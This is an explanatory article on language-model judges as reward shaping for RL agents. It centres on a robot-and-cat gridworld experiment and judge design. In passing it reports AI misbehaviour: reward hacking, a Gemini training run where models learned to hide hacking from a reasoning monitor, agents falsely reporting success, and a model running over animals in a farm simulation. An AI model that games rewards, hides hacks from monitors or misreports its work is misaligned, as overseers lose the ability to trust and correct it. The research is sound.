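# Language model feedback as reward shaping for reinforcement learning agents

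## Rewards, penalties and judges: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play Go and backgammon, to control robots and, since 2022, to train language models at scale. One way to improve the reward is to have a language model judge the agent's actions and reduce the reward for those it considers bad.

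A task's reward needs improving because it usually leaves out most of what people care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward counts only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it, but may not be able to list every possible breakage, and a reward that covers one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest. Whittingham, in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values*, goes further and argues that nobody could write a complete picture of human values into a reward, even if people agreed on those values. That is probably right, but the weaker claim that designers forget things is enough here.

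A person who sees the broken vase knows that something went wrong without needing a rule about vases. A language model can often tell too, because its training text contains many descriptions of what people value and what upsets them. Whittingham adds that the judging model may not need good values of its own, as long as it is helpful and can recognise a bad outcome. But language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, or answers in a particular position, and they are less reliable on complicated matters of fact.

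### A robot, a fruit and a cat

Whittingham's experiment is small enough to introduce the basic terms. A robot on a grid of 14 by 12 tiles has to reach a fruit. A cat sits somewhere between the robot and the fruit, and it dies if the robot rolls over it.

The *state* is where the robot, the fruit and the cat are at one moment. An *action* is one step north, south, east or west. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, in practice a neural network that gives each of the four moves a probability. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the robot faces the fruit or after 100 steps. The *task reward* is zero until the robot faces the fruit, and then it is 1 − 0.9*t*/100, where *t* is the number of steps taken. A robot that arrives in ten steps earns 0.91, and one that arrives in twelve earns 0.892.

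So a two-step detour around the cat lowers the robot's task reward by 0.018, while killing the cat carries no penalty. Wherever the cat blocks the shortest path, the robot gets slightly more reward for running it over than for going around it.

Training aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards from some moment to the end of the episode. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

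$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ at 0.99, the return from the starting tile is about 0.83 for the ten-step route and about 0.80 for the twelve-step route. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

Many algorithms also train a *critic*, a second network that looks at a state and predicts the return from there. The critic makes it possible to estimate the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action turns out than expected:

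$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here *V(s)* is the expected return from state *s* before the agent chooses an action, and *Q(s,a)* is the expected return if it takes action *a* there and then follows its policy. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.80 from the robot's current tile, and a step east leads to a return of 0.83 on average. The step has an advantage of +0.03, so training makes it more likely in that state. Actions with a negative advantage become less likely. A penalty affects training only by changing the advantage, so a penalized action still becomes more likely if its advantage is positive.

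The same terms apply to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, an action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode as the complete response. The reward typically arrives only at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ is nearly always 1.

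### From rewards to a changed policy

Two algorithms recur throughout the literature. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, works in rounds. The current policy plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm uses the critic's predictions to compute an advantage for each action. It then raises the probability of the actions that did better than expected and lowers the others, within a limit. For each action PPO tracks the ratio *w* between its new probability and its old one, and maximises

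$$\min\big(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage no longer improves PPO's objective once the action is 1.2 times as likely as at the start of the round. For an action with a negative advantage, lowering the probability stops helping at 0.8 times. PPO has this limit because the old policy produced the batch, and the advantages apply less to the new policy the further it drifts from the old one. Whittingham trained the robot with PPO.

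The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic, in 2024. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer has that same advantage. GRPO keeps the limit on *w*. Yang and colleagues give two reasons why methods without a critic have become the default for language models. Drawing many answers from one prompt takes few resources because it needs no interaction with an outside environment, and a critic is typically a second full-sized language model, which doubles the memory needed. The drawback is a coarser training signal. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Some recent versions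 of PPO still benefit from a critic on long chains of reasoning.

That coarseness is one form of a general problem called *credit assignment*, which is working out which actions were responsible for a later reward. Suppose the robot crushes the cat at step five but loses reward only when it reaches the fruit at step ten. Only one of the ten moves did the harm. Monte Carlo methods credit every action with the return of the whole episode and rely on many episodes to average out the errors. Temporal-difference methods instead update after each step, using the immediate reward plus the critic's prediction for the next state. A judge that assesses single steps could in principle penalize the harmful step itself, whereas with a judge that sees only whole episodes, the algorithm has to work out which step caused the harm.

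*Reward shaping* means adding to the task reward, or altering it, to influence what the agent learns. Traditionally, the aim was to speed up learning by giving the agent a few hints along the way, while keeping the best policy much the same. A penalty for killing the cat is meant to change the best policy, because the best policy under the old reward is what the designer wants to get rid of. People use the same term for both, and a theorem from 1999 identifies a kind of shaping that does not change which policies are best.

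Shaping can also create opportunities for *reward hacking*, which is earning reward through a flaw in the reward without doing the intended task. In the standard example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a small area, collecting the same items over and over, and never finished the race. Yang and colleagues point out that each component a designer adds to the reward gives the policy one more thing to exploit. A judge's verdict is one such component, and an agent can improve it by behaving better or by behaving in ways that the judge wrongly rates as better.

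### Four jobs for a language model

Language models have several roles in reinforcement learning, which are easy to confuse. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 24 studies from before the end of 2023. It sorts those in which a language model helped to train another agent by what the model supplied: the reward, the goals or the policy. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the reward role in two, making four roles in total, because a model can either assign reward values itself or write a program that computes them.

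A language model that *judges behaviour* receives text or images showing what the agent did and returns a verdict. In a 2023 experiment, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 a description of the task, a user's objective and a text version of an episode's outcome. They asked whether the outcome met the objective and used the answer as the reward.

A language model that *writes reward code* works between training runs, producing a program that then computes the reward. People can read the program, and it needs almost no compute to run. However, it can refer only to things the software can measure, such as positions and speeds, and it can contain errors, as about a tenth of the generated code did in one such system, Text2Reward. A language model that *sets goals* proposes something sensible for the agent to try next, and the agent earns reward according to how closely its behaviour matches the proposal.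 A language model can also *act as the policy*, choosing the actions itself, as every chatbot or coding agent does when a company trains it by reinforcement learning.

The term "language model feedback" properly refers to the job of judging. A training run may use one language model to act and another to judge, and in some systems the same model does both. Because a large judge is slow and expensive to run on every episode, developers often collect a batch of its judgments and train a smaller network, called a *reward model*, to predict them.

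### From shaping theory to language-model judges

The theory of shaping came first, with the theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. OpenAI's InstructGPT applied a similar method to a large language model in 2022. People ranked the language model's outputs, a reward model learned the rankings, and PPO trained the language model against the reward model. In the same year Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced human harmlessness labels with those of a language model, which picked the better of two responses according to written principles. For agents whose task has nothing to do with language, Pternea and colleagues count the experiment by Kwon and colleagues as the first to take its reward from a large language model.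 Image-based rewards followed within months. *VLM-RM* (2023) describes using CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to score an agent against a single phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

Recent work on robots includes *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to generate preferences between raw records of a robot's states and actions, without images. But much of the recent work trains language-model agents. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer screens, describes judges that no longer rely on a fixed log. One system, ProRe, sends probes into the live environment to check whether the agent finished the task. Another, SmartSnap, trains the agent to collect visual evidence of its own success for a judge to inspect. *Long-MDR* (2026), which concerns agents that do long research tasks, combines a judge's score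 with penalties. The judge compares the final answer with a reference and gives it a score *a* between 0 and 1. The reward is then max(0, *a* + *b* − *p*), where *b* is a bonus for completing the task and *p* is a penalty for bad habits such as giving up after very few searches. An answer that scores 0.7 with a penalty of 0.2 and no bonus gets a reward of 0.5. If the agent makes more than one tool call in any round, the reward is 0.

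### Three questions about any penalty

Two rates describe a judge's errors: the catch rate, which is the share of bad behaviour it flags, and the false-flag rate, which is the share of acceptable behaviour it flags by mistake. It also matters which cases the judge gets wrong. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used GRPO to train the language model Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know", with another language model as the judge. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly. The judge, at a strict setting, rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, but it still named the capitals of present-day countries. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During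 RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a model can also learn during training to get past a judge that had tested well beforehand.

A penalty based on a correct verdict can still discourage the wrong behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in which a small training run put reward pressure on the model's written reasoning. The training mostly discouraged the model from talking about hacking. Hacking-related vocabulary became 61% rarer in its reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Bonuses can also encourage the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors.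 OpenAI had applied the rewards responsible only while training a "Nerdy" personality, yet the mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without that personality.

An agent trained with a penalty has usually also had more training, which can alter behaviour by itself. Showing that the penalty caused a change therefore requires a matched control, a second run that is identical except for the penalty. Google had something close to this. In a comparable run where the reward could no longer act on the written reasoning, the talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. Yue and Vance could go further because they had copied a judge's verdicts into a fixed list that they could edit by hand. In a more lenient list, they changed only the twelve verdicts on former capitals, from all accepted to all rejected, and the share of unseen former capitals that Llama refused rose from 5% to 90%.

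## One complete run: a household robot and a cat

Whittingham built the fruit-and-cat game in four working weeks, on a budget of about $100, to see whether a language model's knowledge of human values could reach an agent through its reward. The write-up is undated, but the judge was GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model released on 18 July 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), so the experiment took place after that. The experiment is modest but covers every step from a verdict to a changed policy, with numbers for most of them.

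In an earlier experiment, described in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) sent a robot across a room to fetch milk, with 16 babies on the floor. The robot lost reward when it favoured an action that people would rarely choose in its place. A program stood in for the people. It wandered at random and avoided quiet babies 95% of the time, so somebody still had to write the rule about babies.

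In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, Wang (2024) gave that job to the language model GPT-3.5, which read short descriptions such as "breaking a vase" and scored them from −10 to 10. The score became part of the agent's reward. An agent trained without the scores hit the vase 215 times in 300 test episodes, while the agent trained with them never did. But the scores also kept Wang's agent from stepping onto the vase 30% of the time, regardless of what it had learned so far, so the two agents differed in more than their reward. GPT-3.5 also had an easier task than Whittingham's judge, which had to work out what had happened from pictures instead of reading a description.

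### The robot before any feedback

Jessy Lin and colleagues at UC Berkeley built the original Homegrid for *Learning to Model the World with Language* (2023), to test whether agents can use hints in plain English. The original has 38 household tasks, and the agent sees only part of the house at a time. Whittingham cut Homegrid down to one task and drew a robot, a cat and a bloodstain. The robot's view of the house is a stack of four grids, which mark the robot, the fruit, the cat and the tiles the robot can enter.

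Each episode starts with the robot and the fruit at random positions, at least three tiles apart. The program picks a random point on the straight line between them and puts the cat on the nearest suitable tile. This makes a collision likely but not inevitable, because the robot can't move diagonally. If the fruit is four tiles east and three tiles north across open floor, there are 35 shortest routes to it, and about half of them miss a cat sitting midway, but the task reward doesn't favor those routes.

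Whittingham trained the robot for 13 million steps, or about a million episodes, which took ten hours on a laptop. In 10,000 test episodes, the robot found the fruit 99.0% of the time and the cat survived 37.6% of the time. Most of the surviving cats probably survived only because the layout happened to favor them.

### The judge's verdicts

Whittingham sent all 10,000 episodes to GPT-4o mini, with one picture for each step. The prompt, which never mentioned a cat, described a domestic helper robot and asked what happens in the images. It then asked whether the robot's actions align with human values, first with a detailed explanation and then as true or false. Only the true or false answer counted. When the prompt said "violate human values" instead of "align with human values", almost all the verdicts were negative, which made them useless for training.

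With the final prompt, the verdicts were as follows.

| | Judge approved | Judge disapproved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat alive | 3,748 | 12 | 3,760 |
| Cat dead | 188 | 6,052 | 6,240 |

The catch rate is 97.0% (6,052 of 6,240), and the false-flag rate is 0.3% (12 of 3,760). The judge therefore erred mostly by being too lenient, and nearly 5% of the episodes it approved contained a dead cat.

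The most common mistake was to take the bloodstain for a spill that the robot was "possibly attempting to clean". In some of these answers the judge also got the order of events wrong, describing the robot as moving towards a stain when the pictures showed it moving towards a cat and then away from a stain. The few false alarms included complaints that the robot had dropped objects, which did not appear in the pictures. Whittingham thinks a more realistic drawing style might have helped, but also that a human supervisor would not have made these mistakes. Even a person who was unsure about a red stain where a cat had been would have disapproved.

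Other models also have trouble with time order. *What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026) tested whether five small open-weight models could tell when two neighbouring frames in a short image sequence had been swapped. The best result on any of the four datasets was 57.4%, where guessing would score 50%. People scored between 75% and 91.7% on a sample of the same material. The models were far better at noticing a frame of pure noise, with a best score of 99.6%. A 32-billion-parameter model did better than its smaller relatives on swapped frames, but still worse than it did on noise. GPT-4o mini was not tested, but a similar weakness would be consistent with its good results on most cat deaths. The pictures show a cat and later a bloodstain, so a judge that notices both can guess what happened without following the order. It does need the order to decide whether the robot found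 the stain or made it.

GPT-4o mini does much worse when it has to act. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine language models in charge of tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took two units. GPT-4o mini drove over 162 of the 164 animals it met, although its instructions included moral conduct in its score. One of its messages to the other driver read, "Heading over the pig, delivering crops!" It did steer around rocks, which would have used up fuel if it had hit them, so it could work the controls.

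This fits Whittingham's argument that a judge needs to recognise harm but need not behave well itself. But the two experiments also differ in format, since GPT-4o mini had to describe the scene and explain its view before giving a verdict as a judge, but answered in one line as a driver. That could matter a lot, because Brazilek and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over 4.5% of animals when it could reason first and 94.3% when it could not. GPT-4o mini may recognise harm mainly when it is asked to examine the scene.

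### A cheaper copy of the judge

The 10,000 verdicts cost $20. At that price, judging the million or so episodes in a training run would have cost about $2,000, twenty times the whole budget. Each verdict also took three to six seconds, so a million of them, one after another, would have taken five to ten weeks.

Whittingham therefore trained a reward model on 8,000 of the verdicts and kept the other 2,000 for testing. The model takes the sequence of grids from an episode and outputs a number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the judge would approve. A number above 0.5 counts as approval. The model matched the judge's verdict on 97.6% of the 2,000 test episodes.

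That figure measures how often the reward model agreed with the judge, not how often it was right about the cat. Since the judge disapproved of 61% of the episodes, a network that always predicted disapproval would have scored about 61%. A network that detected whether the cat had died would have scored about 98%, because that is how often the judge was right. The reward model's 97.6% is close to that, and Whittingham suspects that it had learned to detect when the robot and the cat were on the same tile. If so, the reward model may be slightly more accurate than the judge. The judge misread pictures of bloodstains, which the reward model never sees, so the reward model would have had a hard time learning to make the same mistakes.

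But all the test episodes came from the original robot, which nearly always went straight to the fruit. The reward model may have been less accurate on a robot that had learned to move differently.

### How disapproval cancels the reward

The new reward arrives at the end of the episode and depends on the reward model's verdict:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - c\,\dfrac{t}{100} & \text{if the robot reaches the fruit and the verdict is favourable} \\[4pt] R_{\text{unfinished}} & \text{if time runs out and the verdict is favourable} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if the verdict is unfavourable} \end{cases}$$

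Here *t* is again the number of steps taken, and *c* sets how much reward a slow robot loses. Whittingham first set *c* to 0.9, the value used in the task reward.

Suppose the cat sits in a corridor. The robot can reach the fruit in 12 steps by rolling over the cat, or in 20 steps by going around it. The task reward is 1 − 0.9 × 12/100 = 0.892 for the short route and 0.82 for the detour, so the robot gets more reward by running over the cat. Including the judge's verdict reduces the short route's reward to 0 and leaves the detour's at 0.82.

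This formula has no negative terms, so the penalty is the loss of whatever the episode would otherwise have earned. That is enough to discourage the robot. If it usually collects some reward, its critic learns to predict some, and a zero then tends to give the moves that led to it a negative advantage. Other formulas subtract a fixed amount instead.

The middle line of the formula gives a small reward for failing without killing the cat. Otherwise, a robot that can't find the fruit in time would earn 0 whether or not it killed the cat, so it would have no incentive to avoid running the cat over. If the reward is too large, though, the robot may stop looking for the fruit and wait for the episode to end.

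Whittingham worried about the second problem and set the reward for harmless failure at only 0.01 in the first round of training. This would have had little effect on the robot's learning. Whittingham ran PPO with the default settings in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, which include a discount factor of 0.99. At the start of an episode, a reward at step 100 therefore counts for about 37% of its value, which reduces the 0.01 to less than 0.004.

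For the second round, Whittingham raised it to 0.1. With *c* still at 0.9, a robot that reached the fruit on the last possible step would have earned 0.1, the same as one that never arrived. So Whittingham lowered *c* to 0.8, which makes the slowest success worth 0.2.

### Two rounds of training

The first round started from the robot that had learned to find fruit, and the second started from the robot the first produced. Each round added 13 million training steps. Whittingham then tested each robot on 10,000 episodes and counted what happened to the cats, so these figures do not depend on the judge.

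| Robot tested | Cat survives | Fruit found | Mean length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 37.6% | 99.0% | 11.5 |
| After round 1 | 93.6% | 89.9% | 20.7 |
| After round 2 | 96.9% | 94.1% | 17.2 |

Cat deaths fell from 62.4% of episodes to 3.1%. The original robot found the fruit without killing the cat in at most 37.6% of episodes, while the final robot did so in at least 91%.

After the feedback, the robot failed more errands and its episodes got longer, mostly because of those failures. Every failed episode lasts the full 100 steps, and the final robot ran out of time in 5.9% of episodes, up from 1.0%. This is the main reason the mean length of all episodes rose to 17.2 steps. Among successful episodes, the mean was about 10.6 steps before the feedback and 12.0 after the second round, so going around the cat added few steps on average. That makes sense if an equally short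 route was often available.

Whittingham noticed that the trained robot sometimes hesitates, apparently to avoid going near the cat at all, which could make it run out of time. During training, PPO picks moves at random according to the policy's probabilities, so a robot beside the cat will occasionally step on it by accident. In round 2, each step of delay reduces the reward by 0.008 before discounting, and a 1% risk of losing a reward of about 0.84 reduces the expected reward by roughly the same amount. So it can be worth walking an extra tile to stay clear of the cat. But waiting until time runs out earns only 0.1, which makes sense only if the robot would almost certainly kill the cat on the way. The longest hesitations probably mean that the robot had not finished learning.

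Whittingham expects a better reward scheme, better PPO settings or longer training to improve the results further. The second round can't show which of these matters most, since it changed two numbers in the reward and added 13 million steps at the same time.

### What about a dog?

Whittingham does not consider the final robot safe. It still kills some cats, and if the house had a dog, the robot might run it over because it has only learned to avoid cats.

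The design of the experiment makes this worry more serious. The robot's four grids include one for the cat and none for a dog. The robot would presumably avoid a dog marked on the cat's grid, but it could not detect one that was on none of the grids. The reward model reads the same grids, so although GPT-4o mini might well judge a dog's death to be bad, its verdict could not affect the robot until someone added the dog to the grids, collected new verdicts and trained a new reward model. The robot probably learned only a single fact about cats from the judge, however many human values the judge can apply. Although nobody told the judge that the cat mattered, Whittingham knew it did, and had given the cat its own grid and put it in the robot's path. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can supply the value of something the designer has already represented, and a hazard that nobody had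 thought of would be a harder test.

As one remedy, Whittingham suggests giving the agent an explicit model of its environment, so that it can predict the result of an action and ask a language model about that result before acting. A robot that predicted an action would crush a dog could then ask whether that was acceptable, even if it had never seen a dog in training. This depends on good predictions, and Whittingham concedes that learning an accurate model of the real world is a huge unsolved problem.

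It also depends on the judge penalizing harm to the particular animal. All nine models in the tractor experiment drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points, and they always drove over boars more often than pigs. The models were acting as drivers there, and they might treat animals more equally as judges. Still, the cat experiment would be worth repeating with a rat, since few animals attract more sympathy than a cat.

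Whittingham acknowledges the other simplifications. The moral question and the verdict were both binary, whereas real cases would need a judge that can express degrees. The obvious next step would be a slightly richer world, such as a simulated robot arm working next to a fragile vase. A judge that follows instructions could also enforce malicious or short-sighted values as readily as good ones.

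The final robot in the results table had also trained for 39 million steps, compared with 13 million for the original. More practice at fetching fruit is unlikely to have saved many cats by itself, since the task reward never favours a detour, but Whittingham did not report training a copy of the original robot for the extra 26 million steps without the judge.

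## What to show the judge and what to ask it

Whittingham's judge received pictures of whole episodes and returned true-or-false verdicts, which a reward model then learned to reproduce. A judge could instead receive a text log or only the end of an episode, and it could return a score or pick the better of two episodes. These options differ in cost and in the mistakes they typically produce.

### Pictures, logs and how much of the episode

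A text log can give exact positions and speeds, but it omits whatever its designer forgot to record. Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, had a small Mistral language model judge a simulated car on a highway from one row of data per step. In one example, the row listed the action as 0 with no definition. The model interpreted the 0 as no action and marked the car down for not changing lanes or adjusting its speed. The row also recorded a crash, so a low mark was reasonable, but the model's interpretation of the action was a guess.

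Pictures can show things that nobody thought to log, but a judge can misread them, as GPT-4o mini did with the bloodstains, and some changes never appear on a screen. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that used pictures and text on 931 episodes in which agents operated phones. People had labelled each episode as a success or failure. A simple judge that looked at up to 48 screenshots was right 84.9% to 90.9% of the time, depending on the model behind it. A judge that worked mainly from text descriptions of the screen was right 79.0% to 88.2% of the time.

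Giving the judge both a screenshot and the text of the page doesn't necessarily help. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini as a judge of web agents. When it saw only the final screenshot, 64.5% of the episodes it called successful were successful. The figure was 61.5% with only the text and 62.1% with both.

More screenshots help up to a point. With only the final screenshot, the simple phone judge was right 80.5% to 85.5% of the time, and using 48 added 2.4 to 7.0 points. But accuracy was three to four points lower with 192 screenshots, shrunk to the same total number of pixels, than with 48. With GPT-5 mini, 48 screenshots took about 3,500 tokens per episode, and a single one took about 1,000. A more elaborate method used 21,900 tokens and was no more accurate.

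For short robot clips, *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses the first, middle and last frames, because one frame lacks detail and 30 make the query much slower. WebJudge, the judge in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), first rates every screenshot and keeps only the important ones. This needs a separate query for each screenshot, and Wang and colleagues found that it was 3.1 points less accurate on phones than plain sampling and used 20 times as many tokens.

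A judge meant to penalize harm needs frames that show the harm happening. A picture of the last step would have shown Whittingham's judge a bloodstain, but not the robot rolling over the cat. A judge can also assess each step separately, as the driving judge did. This ties each verdict to one action, but a 12-step episode then needs 12 queries, and a step may look harmless until something goes wrong later.

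Language-model agents also write down their reasoning, but showing it to the judge is risky. One of Lù and colleagues' agents had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened one in the first row but wrote that it had picked the right one, and the judge accepted this claim. The reasoning does contain useful information, since Wang and colleagues found that including it made GPT-5 mini about 1.6 points more accurate. But rewarding an agent for convincing the judge during training encourages it to write convincing reasoning. Showing only the actions and their results is probably safer.

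Alternatively, the judge can inspect the environment itself. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that do this after the agent has finished. The judge is told in its prompt that it may receive long pages incomplete, and that it should look at the missing part rather than assume what it contains. Inspecting the environment should help with agents that falsely claim success, but it requires several queries per verdict and an environment that stays as the agent left it.

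### Yes or no, a score or a comparison

A yes/no verdict is short and easy to check against a person's answer, but unlike a score, it can't show that a dead cat is worse than a scratched vase. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini to rate clips of simulated robots on scales such as "bad", "average" and "good". Nearly everything an untrained robot does is bad, so a reward model trained on such ratings tends to predict "bad" for everything. To counter this, Luu and colleagues included every rating level in each training batch and gave the rare ones more weight.

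Comparisons avoid this problem because one episode in most pairs is better than the other. But each query must include two episodes, which roughly doubles the tokens, and the answer indicates only which one was better. When the episodes are equally bad, the judge often reports a difference that doesn't exist.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how easily style sways a judge when it compares two answers directly and when it scores them separately. They took chatbot answers that a judge had rejected in favour of another and rewrote them to be more confident, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time in direct comparisons, but only about 9% of the time when scoring separately. In another test, where both answers followed all the instructions, separate scores were equal for 85% to 93% of the pairs,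 but judges comparing the answers directly declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o mini. The model's average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10, yet it still named winners, and on many questions with nearly equal scores, its choice changed when it was asked again. These experiments used chatbot answers, so the percentages may differ for robots or web agents. Separate scores can also miss small differences, and one judge may give a 5 where another gives a 6.

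A third option is to have the judge rank several episodes at once. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, 2026) reports that reward models trained on such rankings were competitive with those trained on pairwise comparisons. A ranking of four episodes implies the outcomes of six pairwise comparisons, but the judge has to avoid confusing the four episodes with one another.

A judge's verdict depends on which criteria it picks and how rigorously it applies them, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Designers can set the criteria themselves by supplying a list, called a rubric. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve a generic rubric. They showed the model episodes of customer-service agents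 that the judge had labeled incorrectly, along with the correct labels. The new rubric included, for example, a check on whether the agent had actually completed the request.

Of 52 new episodes in which the agent failed, the judge passed nine with the generic rubric and six with the new one. In one of the three it caught only with the new rubric, the booking tool had returned a payment error and the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. Quinn and colleagues describe this as giving undeserved credit "roughly half as often", but the drop from nine to six is only a third, and a difference of three episodes could easily be luck. With either rubric, the judge also failed eight of the ten episodes in which the agent succeeded, so a penalty based on its verdicts would punish most successful episodes.

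The last choice is whether to query the judge directly during training or train a reward model to copy it. Direct queries avoid copying errors but can become expensive. Nazir and Banerjee limited the number of queries by having the judge score a fixed log of driving, then added the scores to the logged rewards and trained a new policy on the result. They report that this worked about as well as unbiased human feedback, which they simulated with a set of rules. A reward model avoids the expense of direct queries, but it may learn a different criterion from the judge's, as the following experiment illustrates.

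### The mouse and the cheese

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, a mouse in a maze game earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese and nothing otherwise. If the cheese is always near the upper right corner during training, the mouse learns to go to the upper right and still goes there when the cheese is elsewhere.

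Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to correct this with GPT-4 Turbo. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right and varied the region's size from 1 to 10. After training the mouse on the task reward for 50 million steps, they gave GPT-4 samples of its behaviour and asked what might go wrong in other settings. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the mouse could not tell the cheese from its location. It also suggested other problems (one answer listed eight), and the researchers chose which to act on.

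They then let the mouse play 158 mazes with the cheese anywhere. They cut every episode off at 50 steps, and the mouse reached the cheese in 46% of them. They formed 1,800 pairs of episodes from mazes of equal size and asked GPT-4 which episode in each pair it preferred. GPT-4 received each maze as a grid of numbers and the mouse's path as a list of coordinates. The prompt told it to name its choice before justifying it, so the justification could not improve the choice. Luu and colleagues asked for the analysis first and found that the quality of the ratings depended heavily on it.

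GPT-4 chose the second episode in 56% of cases and the first in 43%, which shows *position bias*. To correct for it, Nait El Barj and Sautory asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. If GPT-4 chose the same episode both times, that episode got a weight of 1 and the other 0. If its choice changed with the order, each got 0.5. Averaging removes the overall bias, but it gives pairs with conflicting answers the same weights as pairs GPT-4 rated equally good.

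The reward model gives every step a number $\hat r$, and adding these up gives a total for each episode, $S_1$ and $S_2$. The totals determine the predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers episode 1:

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}$$

Training adjusts the model to minimise the *preference loss* over all the pairs, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the weights from GPT-4's answers:

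$$L = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big[\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

If the totals are 2 for episode 1 and 1 for episode 2, the predicted probability that GPT-4 chooses episode 1 is 0.73. The pair then adds 0.31 to the loss if GPT-4 chose episode 1 both times, or 1.31 if it chose episode 2 both times. After a tie, the loss is smallest when the totals are equal. Only the difference between the totals matters, so adding 100 to both would not change the loss. Comparisons can show that one episode is better than another, but not whether either is acceptable.

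Nait El Barj and Sautory tested the reward model on 388 pairs that included at least one maze it had not trained on. When it predicted a clear preference, it matched GPT-4 95% to 97% of the time. But it found only 52% to 53% of GPT-4's clear preferences and mostly predicted ties for the rest. These ties may usefully filter out noise, as Nait El Barj and Sautory believe, but the test used GPT-4's answers as the standard, so it can't show whether the missed preferences were the mistaken ones. The test also sorted whole episodes into classes, whereas the mouse received the model's raw output at each step.

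For the last 25 million of the 75 million training steps, the mouse went back to the original mazes with a new reward:

$$R' = \lambda \hat r + (1-\lambda) R$$

Here *R* is the task reward. With λ at 1 the reward model replaced it completely, and with λ at 0.5 each counted for half. A second mouse trained on the task reward for all 75 million steps.

With λ at 1, the mouse earned more than the second mouse in the test mazes for regions of size 2 to 7 and 9, and about the same for sizes 1, 8 and 10. The largest gain was at size 4. With λ at 0.5, the mouse showed no gain below size 4, but in larger regions the results were close to those with full replacement. Every mouse still earned the maximum in the training mazes.

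GPT-4 was much better at judging paths than at finding them. It correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77 of 100 cases, but solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all of which needed three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as a hopeful sign that a language model can supervise agents at tasks it can't do itself. The result is some evidence for that, but guessing would have scored 50% on the judging task, since half the paths reached the cheese. A short program could have got every case right by comparing the end of the path with the position of the cheese.

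### Did the reward model penalize the corner?

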